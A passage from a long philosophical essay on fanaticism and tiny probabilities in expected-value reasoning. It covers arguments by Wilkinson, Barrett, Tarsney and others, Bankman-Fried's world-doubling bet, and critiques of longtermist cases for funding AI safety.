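- **Recklessness**, which is nearly the same as fanaticism.
- **Timidity**. At some point in a chain like this, no increase in the prize, however vast, can make up for a slight fall in the probability of getting it.
- **Non-transitivity**, which means giving up the principle that lets us chain the trades together.

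They leave non-transitivity mostly to others and concentrate on the first two.

Timidity has strange consequences, though it may sound like common sense. Suppose a raffle offers a 10% chance of a golden ticket that saves 1,000 lives. Changing the ticket so that it saves 10,000 people 99% of the time and 999 otherwise is obviously an improvement. The next change makes it save 100,000 people 99% of the time and 998 otherwise. After 1,000 such changes, the ticket saves 10¹⁰⁰³ people 99% of the time and nobody otherwise, so the overall chance of saving anyone has dropped from 10% to 9.9%. A timid theory can imply that the final raffle is no better than the first, even though every change improved it.

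A timid theory can also make our choices depend on what happens in places we will never affect. Suppose the theory avoids recklessness by putting a ceiling on the value of the world. If enough good things happened long ago in remote galaxies, the world is already near that ceiling, and lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would add almost no value.

The same ceiling produces absurd caution at ordinary odds. Suppose a coin toss gives you 10¹⁰ happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. If 10¹⁰ years already takes you close enough to the ceiling, you should refuse to trade this for a toss that gives you 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads but adds one second to the misery on tails.

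Even timid people sometimes have to back long shots. In another of Beckstead and Thomas's cases, historians in a utopia are almost certain that the past was wonderful too, but can't quite rule out a conspiracy to hide its horrors. If the past was wonderful, the world's value is already near its upper limit, and helping everyone alive adds very little. A timid theory may therefore favour a policy that helps a few people only if the conspiracy theory is true over one that helps everyone alive if it is false.

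Recklessness has troubles of its own, and the oldest is the St Petersburg gamble. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. If that happens on the first toss you save 2 lives, on the second 4, on the third 8, and so on. The expected number of lives is

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞

However the coin lands, you save a finite number of lives, so on this reckoning the gamble is better than any of its possible outcomes. Someone who played and saved a million people would want to trade that outcome for another play. Beckstead and Thomas show that a reckless theory has similar problems even if it doesn't maximise expected value, as long as it accepts some weak principles for comparing gambles.

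Reckless people also become obsessed with infinite value. If a tiny chance of a big enough finite prize is better than any sure thing, the same chance of an infinite prize must be better too. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that our descendants are almost certain infinite value is impossible and have the resources to build a magnificent finite utopia. If they are reckless, they will probably spend nearly everything on research into infinite value instead, and keep doing so as the evidence against it mounts. The practical difference may be smaller for people alive now, because a flourishing civilisation is probably the best route to infinite value as well. But their reasons for acting would still be odd, since the main reason to give up smoking, for example, would be the chance of living until someone discovers how to give you infinite value.

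Their last argument is awkward for effective altruism's founders. Suppose you think recklessness is probably false but give it some credence, and you handle moral uncertainty the way expected utility theory handles uncertainty about facts. Your overall utility function is then a weighted sum of those of the theories you take seriously:

u = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ

If any one of these has no upper limit, the sum has none either, so giving any weight to a reckless theory, however small, makes you reckless. MacAskill and Ord, with Krister Bykvist, defended an expected-value approach to moral uncertainty in a 2020 book, so they can't easily dismiss fanaticism by saying they doubt it. They could give up the approach for extreme cases, and Beckstead and Thomas think their own result might be a good reason to do so.

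Beckstead and Thomas end by calling all the options "deeply unpalatable" and don't choose between them.

### The case for fanaticism

Wilkinson accepts such reasoning. He begins with a wager named after the physicist Freeman Dyson. You can give $2,000 either to a charity that will certainly prevent a death from malaria or to one that does speculative research on computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter that should be common in the far future. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably doesn't, the research might allow infinitely many blissful lives. The research therefore has the higher expected value even if its chance of success is one in 10¹⁰⁰. Wilkinson admits that he finds this counterintuitive.

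He gives that intuition little weight because people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment, jurors were equally likely to convict on fingerprint evidence whether its false-positive rate was 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. In another, many people judged an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm to be no worse than one with no risk at all. If we are inclined to treat even 1% as zero, which we know is a mistake, we will naturally do the same with one in 10¹⁰⁰.

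The philosopher Bradley Monton objects that maximising expected value works well for someone who can repeat a bet many times, but no human life is long enough for a one-in-a-quadrillion bet to be likely to pay off. Wilkinson finds this reasonable when only your own life is at stake. In ethics, however, he replies that countless people are making decisions, and if they all maximise expected value, some of the long shots will pay off. This reply seems weaker for existential risk, because donors who try to prevent the same catastrophe are all betting on one future, and if the catastrophe happens, no other bets will make up for it. Wilkinson also suggests that the universe may contain infinitely many decision-makers, in which case other civilisations would share the risk.

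Most defenders of fanatical conclusions have accepted them only because expected value theory requires them, but Wilkinson wants arguments that don't assume that theory. He regards the chain of gambles as the weakest, since a critic can say that one of its steps fails. His next argument starts from the principle that if one gamble is better than another, it should stay better when we multiply every prize in both by the same number. People who reject fanaticism must either deny this principle or let minuscule differences in probability determine their choices. For example, someone whose utility has an upper limit might prefer a 90% chance of saving two people to saving one for certain, and then reverse that preference when both prizes are a trillion times larger.

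His strongest arguments are about ancient history. The idea is easiest to see with small numbers, which Barrett supplies. Compare a sure thing that saves one life with a long shot that has a 20% chance of saving 1,000. (20% is far too high to be Pascalian, but the method works for any probability.) Now add some lives that nobody can affect, such as an unknown number of happy people in ancient Egypt. The five columns are equally likely:

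| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sure thing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Egypt | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Long shot + Egypt | 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Sure thing + Egypt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

With Egypt included, both options offer an equal chance of 1, 2, 3 or 4 lives. In the remaining 20% of cases, the long shot gives 1,000 and the sure thing gives 5. The long shot is therefore better by stochastic dominance, a principle that almost every decision theory includes. If events in ancient Egypt shouldn't affect what we do today, the long shot must also be better without them, which is the fanatical conclusion.

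An opponent of fanaticism could say that Egypt does matter, and choose the long shot only while the facts about Egypt are uncertain. Wilkinson thinks this is even worse. Such a person knows she would go back to the sure thing if she learned how many happy Egyptians there were, whatever the number, yet she refuses to act on that judgment now.

The EA Forum post *Expected value theory is fanatical, but that’s a good thing* made much the same case, but Wilkinson could name few other defenders. One was Derek Parfit, the Oxford philosopher whose work on future generations influenced many effective altruists.

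### Barrett's defence of moderation

Barrett replies to Wilkinson that fanaticism looks worse on reflection. He gives the example of a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of producing 10²⁷ happy lives, which has a million times the expected value of saving a thousand people for sure. Our first reaction to this choice might come from poor intuitions about small numbers, but we discover the problems of the St Petersburg gamble and the pursuit of infinity by thinking harder.

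Barrett treats the chain of gambles as a version of an ancient puzzle. Taking one grain of sand from a heap never seems to stop it from being a heap, yet if you keep going, you end up with a single grain. Nobody concludes that a single grain is a heap. The word "heap" is vague, and Barrett thinks "negligible" is vague in the same way when applied to probabilities. A slightly lower chance of a far bigger prize is better as long as both chances are clearly worth considering, but a negligible chance isn't better than a substantial one. There is no exact step where chances become negligible, so each step in the chain seems acceptable.

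This explains why each trade is tempting without requiring us to accept all 2,000. But it gives little help to someone whose options fall in the grey area, which could easily include a single donor's chance of preventing a catastrophe.

Barrett also argues that the Egyptian argument proves too much. He relies on a result from the philosopher Jeffrey Sanford Russell, whose *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) examines Wilkinson's argument and that of Beckstead and Thomas. The result concerns two imaginary gambles, Leftie and Rightie, which depend on the same pointer and the same series of coin tosses. If the pointer lands on the left, Leftie saves 2 lives, while Rightie saves 4, 8, 16 or more, depending on the coin. If it lands on the right, their outcomes are swapped. Each gamble has a ½ chance of saving 2 lives, a ¼ chance of saving 4, and so on, so they must be equally good.

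Adding a copy of Leftie to each gamble produces a pair of Lefties and a mixed pair of Leftie and Rightie. Two Lefties always yield double what one does, which gives a ½ chance of 4 lives, a ¼ chance of 8 and a ⅛ chance of 16. Leftie and Rightie together always yield 2 lives plus one of the larger prizes, which gives a ½ chance of 6, a ¼ chance of 10 and a ⅛ chance of 18. The mixed pair is clearly better, even though both pairs come from adding the same gamble to two equally good ones. So if value has no upper limit, stochastic dominance contradicts the principle that such additions make no difference to how two gambles compare. Fanatics face this contradiction too, and must restrict one of the two principles. Barrett argues that no way of doing so gives them an advantage over every moderate view.

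Which moderate view we adopt matters a great deal for existential risk. Suppose there is already a 1% chance of a future with 10²⁷ lives, and a research project would raise that chance by 10⁻¹⁸. A moderate who ignores only outcomes that are very unlikely overall still has to count the increase, because a 1% chance isn't negligible, and is as fanatical here as anyone who maximises expected value. Barrett prefers to ignore tiny probabilities of making an enormous difference, so he would leave the increase out. His rule could exclude many individual donations to AI safety, even if the baseline risk is high.

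### Tarsney's middle position

Tarsney (2026) argues in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* that rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks and rules out only the most thoroughgoing forms of fanaticism and of its opposite.

Tarsney's argument against complete fanaticism uses the St Petersburg gamble. Suppose a thorough fanatic has played it and knows what she won, and someone offers to exchange her winnings for a new gamble of the same type with slightly worse prizes. She will agree however much she won, because she prefers any such gamble to any finite result. She can therefore predict that she will end up with the worse gamble, although she could have kept the better one. Tarsney takes this as evidence that her preferences are irrational.

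He has a different objection to complete anti-fanaticism. Real decisions are rarely between a certainty and a long shot, the choice philosophers usually consider. A vote, like work on existential risk, slightly raises a chance of success that was already substantial. People who find fanaticism repugnant should object to it in these cases too. To satisfy them, a theory has to rank some definite improvement above any sufficiently small shift in probability, however much is at stake.

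Under such a theory, a series of improvements can leave you exactly where you started. Suppose you always prefer saving one extra life for certain to avoiding a one-in-a-million risk, no matter how many lives are at risk. Imagine a million equally likely futures. You accept a deal that saves one more person in every future but kills a million people in the first. You then accept the same deal for the second future, the third and so on. After a million deals, each of which you considered an improvement, every future has gained a million lives and lost a million.

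Theories that merely cap utility avoid this circle, and Tarsney considers them permissible. He also permits people to leave some of their preferences open, so that they never commit to a point at which they would stop taking long shots. Two donors who agree about every probability could therefore, in principle, rationally disagree about whether to fund AI safety or malaria nets. Tarsney thinks there is less room for disagreement in practice, because our uncertainty about the rest of the universe often gives us reason to choose the option with the higher expected value.

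Most of these papers came out of the Global Priorities Institute or first appeared in its working paper series. Publishing there doesn't make someone an effective altruist, but the institute's research was central to the movement's thinking, and the institute never settled on whether to accept Pascalian reasoning.

### Bankman-Fried's double-or-nothing bet

Bankman-Fried accepted such reasoning more plainly than any other prominent effective altruist. In March 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen interviewed him for the podcast *Conversations with Tyler* and described a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth somewhere else and a 49% chance that everything disappears. Cowen asked whether he would play, and whether he would keep playing, double or nothing.

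Bankman-Fried was willing to go on, provided that the new Earth would really double the value and wouldn't just occupy a place that people would have settled anyway. Cowen suggested that he would end up gambling the world out of existence. Bankman-Fried answered that he wouldn't necessarily, since he might end up with "an enormously valuable existence" instead.

If the value of the world is proportional to the number of Earths, one round gives

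EV = 0.51 × 2 + 0.49 × 0 = 1.02 Earths

and n rounds give 1.02ⁿ. After 20 rounds the expected value is 1.49 Earths, up by about half. The chance that anything is left is 0.51²⁰, or about 1.4 in a million. All of the expected value lies in the one case where every round succeeds and there are 1,048,576 Earths. If he never stops, destruction is certain.

This is the devil's bargain at much worse odds, and it shows a weakness in rules that ignore small probabilities. A person who disregards chances below one in a million would refuse to commit to 21 rounds in advance. But if she considers each round separately, she sees a 51% chance every time, so the rule never applies. She needs either to treat the whole series as one choice or to dislike the risk of losing everything even at ordinary odds. Professional gamblers usually do the latter. Under the Kelly criterion, a standard formula for growing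 a bankroll as fast as possible over time, a gambler would stake only 2% of the bankroll on a bet like this.

Bankman-Fried seems to have meant what he said. Caroline Ellison, the former head of his trading firm, Alameda Research, testified at his 2023 fraud trial that he had talked about being happy to flip a coin that would destroy the world on tails, as long as heads made the world more than twice as good.

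Bankman-Fried's willingness to bet the Earth isn't evidence that other leaders shared it. When FTX collapsed in November 2022, MacAskill wrote that effective altruists should firmly oppose the idea that the ends justify the means. That is an objection to fraud, and someone who accepted Cowen's game could share it. Karnofsky had come closer to addressing the bet itself two months earlier, in an essay arguing that maximisation is perilous because we are so unsure what to maximise. He urged effective altruists to temper their ideas with pluralism and moderation.

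## Critics who say the case for safety still rests on tiny probabilities

Few prominent effective altruists reason the way Bankman-Fried did, and critics can accept that. Their strongest argument is that even people who reject Pascalian reasoning must rely on tiny probabilities to put existential risk ahead of nearly every other cause.

### A dilemma

Someone who defends safety work can appeal to the danger to people alive today. The probabilities may then not be tiny, but the stakes are about 8 billion lives, and safety work has to be judged by the same standards as malaria nets and vaccines. Or they can claim that preventing extinction matters far more than almost anything else, but then they have to count everyone who might live over the next billion years and multiply that number by the small chance that a donation secures those people's future.

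An example from a draft of Greaves and MacAskill's paper on strong longtermism shows how much depends on the choice. A philanthropist called Shivani has $10,000 to give. The draft supposes that $1 billion of well-targeted grants would cut the probability of an AI catastrophe by 0.001%, that smaller gifts have proportional effects, and that a quadrillion (10¹⁵) lives lie ahead. Shivani's gift is one 100,000th of a billion dollars, so it cuts the risk by 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰. Malaria nets, in the same draft, save a life for every $3,500. The middle row below is an addition, and assumes that the catastrophe would kill everyone:

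| Use of $10,000 | Calculation | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| Malaria nets | 10,000 ÷ 3,500 | 2.9 |
| AI safety, counting people alive today | 10⁻¹⁰ × 8 billion | 0.8 |
| AI safety, counting a quadrillion future lives | 10⁻¹⁰ × 10¹⁵ | 100,000 |

On Greaves and MacAskill's illustrative figures, Shivani should buy nets if she cares only about people alive today. If she counts the far future, AI safety is better by a factor of 35,000. But the figures are only an illustration, and if safety grants were four times as effective, AI safety would be slightly better than nets even without the far future. So the dilemma doesn't show that safety work is a poor use of money, though it does suggest that when only living people count, the comparison is close enough for new evidence to reverse the result.

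Critics reject the obvious defense, that the risk is substantial and the future is vast. They argue that a 10% risk of catastrophe isn't a 10% chance of preventing one, which Thornley also stresses, and that nobody knows whether the future will be vast.

Some defenders use ordinary reasoning about risk. According to *The basic argument for AI safety*, a post on the EA Forum, even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, a technology that humanity might not survive calls for urgent investigation and precautions. A commenter replied that AI risk already gets plenty of attention, so it scores poorly on neglectedness, one of the tests effective altruists apply to every cause.

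### The charge in the press

In *The Great AI Swindle*, a short essay for the website Edge, Evans (2015) called worry about superintelligence "the smart person's Kool Aid". He accepted that superintelligent machines might pose some danger but thought that other risks this century were more pressing and more probable. He accused people who worry about AI of Pascal's mugging, because they argue that even a very low probability of extinction deserves some thought. He also pointed out that some of the argument's supporters had been the first to identify the fallacy.

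Dylan Matthews, a journalist who had often written favourably about effective altruism, brought the charge to a wider audience that August. In his Vox article *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015), about a conference of effective altruists in California, he worried that a movement once mostly concerned with global poverty was turning to AI. *My expected value is bigger than yours* (2021) quotes an excerpt in which he says that when he raised doubts, people commonly answered that even an infinitesimal increase in the odds of 10⁵² future lives would do more good than ending poverty.

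Matthews objected that this logic could be used to defend just about anything, and that the probabilities were "literally just made up". With 10⁵² lives at stake, giving $1,000 to MIRI would save an expected 10³⁵ lives if it cut the risk by 10⁻¹⁷, but only 10⁻¹³ of a life if it cut the risk by 10⁻⁶⁵. The argument works only if we can tell these cases apart, and Matthews didn't believe anyone could. Several effective altruists replied in *Effective altruism is a big tent* that the movement should take his criticisms seriously.

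Alexander (2015), however, argued in *Stop Adding Zeroes* that nobody should use a probability like 10⁻⁶⁵ for the effect of a donation just because they don't expect the donation to work very well. He calculated that a probability of around 10⁻⁶⁵ is about the chance that, in a given second, a tornado sucks an AI researcher into the air, a meteorite hits him and terrorists blow him up, just after a tied election between Trump and Sanders and the researcher's second lottery win in a row.

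He was right about the number, but Matthews was estimating a reduction in risk, which is the difference between two probabilities. If a gift to an AI charity is almost as likely to speed up dangerous AI as to prevent it, the two effects could nearly cancel. They probably wouldn't cancel so exactly that only 10⁻⁶⁵ remained, but we might not know whether the gift helps or harms, and multiplying by 10⁵² makes that uncertainty worse.

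Alexander also said that the AI risk movement neither depends on this argument nor uses it very often. Yet in the same essay he claimed that you have to stretch your credulity to find numbers for which Bostrom's argument fails. Matthews was reporting what people at the conference had told him, and Karnofsky had met the same argument among MIRI's supporters.

The New Yorker also profiled Bostrom in 2015, and attributed to him the view that "even the tiniest step" towards reducing the chance of extinction is nearly infinitely valuable. One effective altruist reported on the EA Forum that Bostrom denied having put the argument to the journalist that way. That may be so, but another pointed out that the figures in the profile came straight from Bostrom's 2013 paper.

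### Critics of strong longtermism

In late 2020 Vaden Masrani, a machine-learning researcher, criticised the draft that contains Shivani's choice, mainly for comparing careful measurement with guesswork. GiveWell calculates the cost of saving a life with malaria nets from data, while the AI figure depends on assumptions about what a billion dollars would achieve and how many people will ever live. Because no data constrain those assumptions, he argued, a longtermist can always adjust them until the far future takes priority. Someone could even use the same method to argue for defunding work on existential risk, by inventing "super x-risks" with still larger stakes.

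This is a good reason to distrust the estimate of 100,000 lives. But a probability that nobody has measured isn't necessarily tiny. Nobody has measured the chance of nuclear war in the next decade either, and governments still have to act on some view of it.

Masrani also argued that the expected value of the future is undefined. In an infinite row of alternating black and white balls, half seem to be black. But you can rearrange the same balls so that two black ones come before each white one, and then two thirds seem to be black. If the black balls are futures in which humanity dies out, the "probability" of extinction depends on the order in which we list the futures. Mathematicians avoid this with a measure, a rule that gives each group of outcomes a definite share of the total, but Masrani denied that we have one for possible futures.

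This argument would also rule out estimating the benefits of malaria nets. There are infinitely many ways the world could go after someone buys a net, but GiveWell can still estimate how many children will survive by sorting the possibilities into a few broad groups and giving each a probability. A forecaster can do the same with extinction, though on much weaker evidence.

Émile Torres, a former longtermist who had published a book defending the general idea, wrote the best-known attacks. In *Against longtermism*, a 2021 essay for Aeon, Torres called it "quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today". *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*, published in Current Affairs that July, had presented the objection as a choice between two buttons. One saves a million living people, and the other raises the chance that 10¹⁴ future people will exist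 by one millionth of one percentage point. The expected gain from the second is also a million people (10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁴), so Torres argued that Greaves and MacAskill would have to toss a coin to decide which to push. Torres thought the same reasoning would make a climate disaster that killed billions a minor setback, as long as civilisation recovered.

Part of this objection doesn't depend on small probabilities. If the second button were certain to create a million extra people, Torres would presumably still want to push the first. Someone who thinks that saving a life matters more than creating one can reject the trade whatever the probability.

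Defenders argued that Torres had described them unfairly. *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* argued that Torres quoted selectively. Torres quoted Bostrom as saying that reducing existential risk should be priorities one to four, but left out the start of the sentence, which limits the claim to standard utilitarians.

Haydn Belfield, in *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'*, conceded that many of the criticisms of Bostrom were right, and called his talk of minute reductions in risk "very counterintuitive". But Belfield argued that longtermists don't need that argument. Ord puts existential risk this century at one in six, and Belfield thought that the right policies, such as robust arms control, could cut it by 1–10%. Trillions of people could live in the future even if humanity never leaves Earth. That is a good answer for a government choosing between policies,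 but a donor with $10,000 can only make an arms control treaty very slightly more likely.

### A mugger who needs no magic

Balfour's dialogue, in which a stranger talks Pascal's descendant into buying him a pint, applies the mugging directly to existential risk. Bostrom's mugger had to claim magical powers to make his offer large enough. In the pub, the large numbers come from published research:

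1. Pascal agrees that he maximises expected value, sets no upper limit on it, isn't averse to risk and counts future people equally.
2. The mugger hands him excerpts from Bostrom, Ord and Beckstead. Pascal suspects a forgery, checks them online and finds that they are real. He accepts that ten quadrillion people could still be born.
3. The mugger tells him about the coming plague. The only factory that can make a vaccine in time belongs to the brewery that makes the beer, and it is £2 behind on its electricity bill. Pascal finds this ludicrous, but he can't call it impossible, and a one-in-a-quadrillion chance that it is true is enough to make him buy the pint.

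Pascal has checked the reward himself, so he can doubt only that the pint has anything to do with it.

In the second half of the dialogue, the mugger warns Pascal that he will now be mugged "by the future of humanity itself", because any action might affect the risk of extinction. If Pascal drives to one grocery shop, he might crash into an envoy who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal answers with an equally silly reason to go there. The shop's packaging is a calming blue, while the other shop's is a fierce orange, so his custom might help keep the shop open, and its packaging might soothe some future leader out of a rash decision. He hopes that the two stories cancel out. The mugger replies that they won't cancel exactly, and that with so much at stake Pascal must choose where to shop based on even the smallest difference. The same reasoning might even require him to commit murder.

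The mugger is right that the two risks are unlikely to be equal. But Pascal has no good way to tell which is larger, so the principle that is supposed to govern his whole life gives him almost no guidance about groceries. This is a problem for anyone who accepts all of Pascal's assumptions in step 1, but less of a problem for safety researchers, unless their work is as unlikely to make a difference as the pint.

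On Shivani's figures, giving to AI safety uncomfortably resembles giving to the mugger. If she gave AI safety only the price of the pint, about $2.50, she would cut the risk by 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁴, just 25 times the chance that Pascal gives the mugger's story. But a billion dollars of such small gifts would together, on the same assumptions, cut the risk by one in 100,000, whereas buying more pints wouldn't make the mugger's story any more likely to be true.

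### Which probability is supposed to be tiny?

The blogger Ozy Brennan wrote *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, online by May 2026, while researching a magazine article. Brennan had been asking people in AI safety how likely humanity was to go extinct within ten years, and they gave answers such as 10%, 20%, 50% and occasionally 99%. Brennan's own guess was about 1%, roughly the share of people with red hair. People who develop batteries or malaria vaccines would be baffled by the question. Brennan concluded that not being sure a technology won't kill everyone is enough to justify strict regulation.

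A commenter on the EA Forum replied that this misses what critics mean. People who compare strong longtermism to Pascal's wager often accept that extinction may be fairly likely, but they think there is only a tiny probability that the future will contain septillions of people. The commenter agreed that a 10% risk of extinction matters a great deal whatever one thinks of the far future, and objected only to the claim that tiny reductions in risk outweigh every other concern.

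The commenter added that a high risk of extinction makes the comparison with Pascal more apt, because humanity is then less likely to reach a vast future. This is only partly right. Suppose that an action cuts the risk of an AI catastrophe by d, and that if we survive AI, there is a probability q of a future with N lives. The action's expected value from that future is

d × q × N

This formula doesn't include the overall risk from AI. A 90% risk makes a vast future less likely, but it doesn't reduce the value of averting the catastrophe. That value falls only if q is low, either because other dangers remain or because AI stays dangerous century after century. The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that persistently high risks like these reduce the value of the future.

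Thorstad also doubts the substantial estimates. In *Epistemics (Part 10)*, he criticises people who assign "nontrivial probabilities" to strong and implausible claims without substantial new evidence. One can always think of more high-stakes possibilities, just as a critic of Pascal can always name another god, so a defender who gives one of them a probability of 1% needs extensive argument for that one in particular.

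In a comment on Brennan's original post, someone who works in AI safety raised another version of the charge, suggesting that even if the risk isn't tiny, a typical person may be able to change it only by a tiny amount. Brennan's figures don't rebut this objection or the one about the far future, but they do rebut the belief that AI safety researchers themselves consider extinction wildly improbable.

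In an earlier exchange on the same forum, a defender argued that the case for most work on existential risk doesn't depend on galaxies full of digital minds, and that a trillion future people would be enough. With 10 billion people alive at a time and lives of 80 years, reaching a trillion would take 8,000 years, not the 800 the defender gave. The critic agreed that the case for most of this work depends only on extinction being very bad, but warned that outsiders distrust this reply when it comes from people who also believe in astronomical stakes. The critic, a vegan who takes part in animal welfare campaigns, compared this to the suspicion people naturally feel when a vegan argues that a particular kind of farming is needlessly cruel.

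### Premises that evidence could change

Much of the dispute is about facts, although some of them are hard to establish:

| Factual premise | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| AI has a substantial chance of causing an existential catastrophe | Tests of AI systems, accidents and near misses, forecasters' records on related questions |
| Another grant or researcher would reduce that chance | Whether safety methods work, and whether companies and governments adopt them |
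| Other causes do less good for the same money | Field trials and cost data, which are far better for malaria nets than for AI safety |
| A civilisation that survives AI will probably last a very long time | Rates of other catastrophes, whether those rates fall, and whether people can settle space |

Someone who cares only about people alive today needs the first three premises. The fourth matters to those who claim that safety work outranks nearly everything else. We can't determine by experiment whether creating a person is as good as saving one, or whether we should ever base a decision on a one-in-a-trillion chance.

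## How small a probability must be to count as Pascalian

Few people object to acting on a 1% chance of saving many lives, but most balk at a chance of one in 10²⁶. Proposals for where to draw the line differ enormously. Nicolaus Bernoulli, the Swiss mathematician who invented the St Petersburg gamble, suggested in 1714 that people should treat very small probabilities as zero. *Expected value theory is fanatical, but that's a good thing* lists d'Alembert and Buffon among the eighteenth-century writers who agreed. Buffon, a French naturalist, drew the line at 1 in 10,000. That was roughly the chance that a healthy 56-year-old man would die within a day, a risk such men didn't worry about.

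Monton revived Bernoulli's idea in a 2019 paper and named it Nicolausian discounting. He lets people choose their own threshold, within reason. His own is about one in 2 quadrillion, and Buffon's is 200 billion times as high.

In *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, Lewis instead looks for probabilities that are clearly large enough to act on. He suggests one in a million as a very conservative limit, because people routinely guard against risks between one in a million and one in 1,000 and consider this prudent. For example, a jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, so airlines use aircraft that can fly on one engine, and pilots rehearse losing the other on take-off. Fewer than one flight in a million ends in a fatal crash caused by engine failure. Lewis calls 10⁻¹⁰ "reasonably pascalian" but doesn't say exactly where the Pascalian range begins.

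*Some thoughts on fanaticism* reports a similar comparison by Greaves and MacAskill. Cycling 35 miles or driving 500 miles carries a risk of death of about one in a million, and nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a helmet or a seatbelt. In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2019) argues instead from our uncertainty about the rest of the universe and arrives at a threshold near one in a billion.

| Probability | What it describes |
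|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) | Buffon's threshold |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | An engine failing on a typical airline flight |
| 8 in a million | Serious injury from crossing a road once without looking |
| 1 in a million (10⁻⁶) | Lewis's conservative limit; death while cycling 35 miles or driving 500 |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million | A "planet killer" asteroid hitting Earth in a given century |
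| 2 in a billion | Death while driving one mile |
| 1 in a billion (10⁻⁹) | Tarsney's approximate line, when the alternative is saving one life |
| 1 in 2 quadrillion (5 × 10⁻¹⁶) | Monton's threshold |
| 1 in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶) | The chance that Bostrom's Pascal gives the mugger |
| 10⁻³⁰ | Tarsney's example of a chance that people may reasonably decline |
| Below 1 in a googol (10⁻¹⁰⁰) | Yudkowsky's prior for a stranger who can save a googol lives by magic |
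| 1 in 3↑↑↑↑3 | The leverage penalty on the threat in Yudkowsky's original mugging |

Monton would refuse Bostrom's mugger, but the probability in that case is only just below his threshold. The probabilities in Yudkowsky's mugging cases are far below every proposed threshold, and a 1% risk of catastrophe is far above all of them. The disputed range runs from about 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹⁶. On Greaves and MacAskill's illustrative figures, Shivani's $10,000 gift reduces the risk of an AI catastrophe by 10⁻¹⁰, which is within that range.

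### Treating small probabilities as zero

In the simplest form of small-probability discounting, you assume that no outcome with a probability below your threshold will happen, then choose the option with the highest expected value. With a threshold of one in a million, Charity Z's 10⁻²⁶ chance of saving 10²⁷ people is worth nothing, while Charity B's 1% chance of saving 1,000 keeps its full value.

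One difficulty is that a large risk can be made up of many small ones. Suppose a driver ignores any risk below one in 100 million. Each mile carries a risk of 2 in a billion, so she never sees a reason to fasten her seatbelt for the next mile. After 500 miles she has run a risk of one in a million, which is 100 times her threshold. Lewis makes the same point about crossing the road without looking, which is much more dangerous as a lifelong habit than as a single lapse. He therefore revises his limit so that a risk isn't Pascalian if it reaches one in a million on at least one reasonable way of dividing it up.

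The obvious fix is to judge a whole policy instead of a single action. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* puts the lifetime chance of dying in a car crash at about 1 in 100, which is high enough to justify a habit of wearing a seatbelt. The essay applies the same reasoning to donations. A $10 donation may reduce existential risk by a negligible amount, but it counts if it is part of humanity's plan to spend a trillion dollars and the whole plan makes a real difference to that risk.

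A commenter on the essay doubted that wearing a seatbelt is comparable to giving to AI safety. If you talk yourself out of wearing a seatbelt today, you will probably do it again tomorrow, so your reasoning exposes you to the combined risk of many trips. You have much less influence over what other donors do. Someone could therefore discount small probabilities, always wear a seatbelt, and still see no reason to give to AI safety. A threshold alone can't settle which risks to discount, because the answer depends on whose actions we add together.

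Another difficulty is that the verdict depends on how finely we describe the outcomes. Suppose a vaccine project has a 1 in 100,000 chance of saving about a million people, which is above a threshold of one in a million. If we instead list every exact number of people it might save, from 950,001 to 1,050,000, each outcome has a probability of about one in 10 billion, and under the rule we would ignore them all.

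We could group outcomes together until each group is likely enough to count, but that can bring back fanaticism. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* considers a gamble with a 1 in 1.5 million chance of a prize of ten million and an equal chance of a prize of one. Grouping the two prizes gives a 1 in 750,000 chance of about five million on average. That passes the threshold and beats a certain prize of one, even though all the gamble's appeal comes from a chance we had decided to ignore. The essay proposes grouping only prizes of similar size, such as those within a factor of ten of each other. It admits that this fails for a gamble with two million equally likely prizes, each a hundred times larger than the last, but argues that no theory evaluates that gamble sensibly.

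Discounting can also lead people to choose an option that is certain to turn out worse. Suppose someone can either save one life for certain or enter a lottery with two million equally likely results, which save 2, 3, 4 and so on up to 2,000,001 lives. Every result of the lottery is better than saving one life, but each has a probability of only 1 in 2 million. Someone who gives probabilities that small a weight of zero will choose to save one life.

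Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, points out further problems with excluding improbable states of the world. People who exclude them are indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between a risk of something bad and an equal risk of something much worse. They also refuse any bet on an excluded state, however good the odds, because they treat its probability as zero.

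### Trimming the best and worst cases

Tail discounting avoids several of these problems. You rank an option's possible outcomes from worst to best, discard those at each end up to some total probability, such as 0.01%, and calculate the expected value of the rest. In the lottery with two million results, you would discard the 200 worst and the 200 best. The others save about a million lives on average, so you would choose the lottery. It doesn't matter how finely you describe the outcomes, because only their order and total probability count. If two options are equal after trimming, you can use the discarded outcomes to break the tie, so that you never ignore an improvement that has no downside.

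Cibinel (2023) argues that this repair isn't enough. Any precise procedure for ignoring small probabilities, including tail discounting, leads either to verdicts much like the fanatical ones it was meant to prevent or to circular preferences. Letting the threshold vary with context doesn't help.

Tail discounting also shares the weakness Barrett found in ignoring only outcomes that are unlikely overall. Suppose there is a 10% chance of catastrophe, a donation would cut it by 10⁻¹², and survival would lead to 10¹⁶ future lives. Trimming removes only the worst 0.01% of outcomes, and the donation changes what happens at the 10% mark. A tail discounter therefore values it at almost exactly

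10⁻¹² × 10¹⁶ = 10,000 lives

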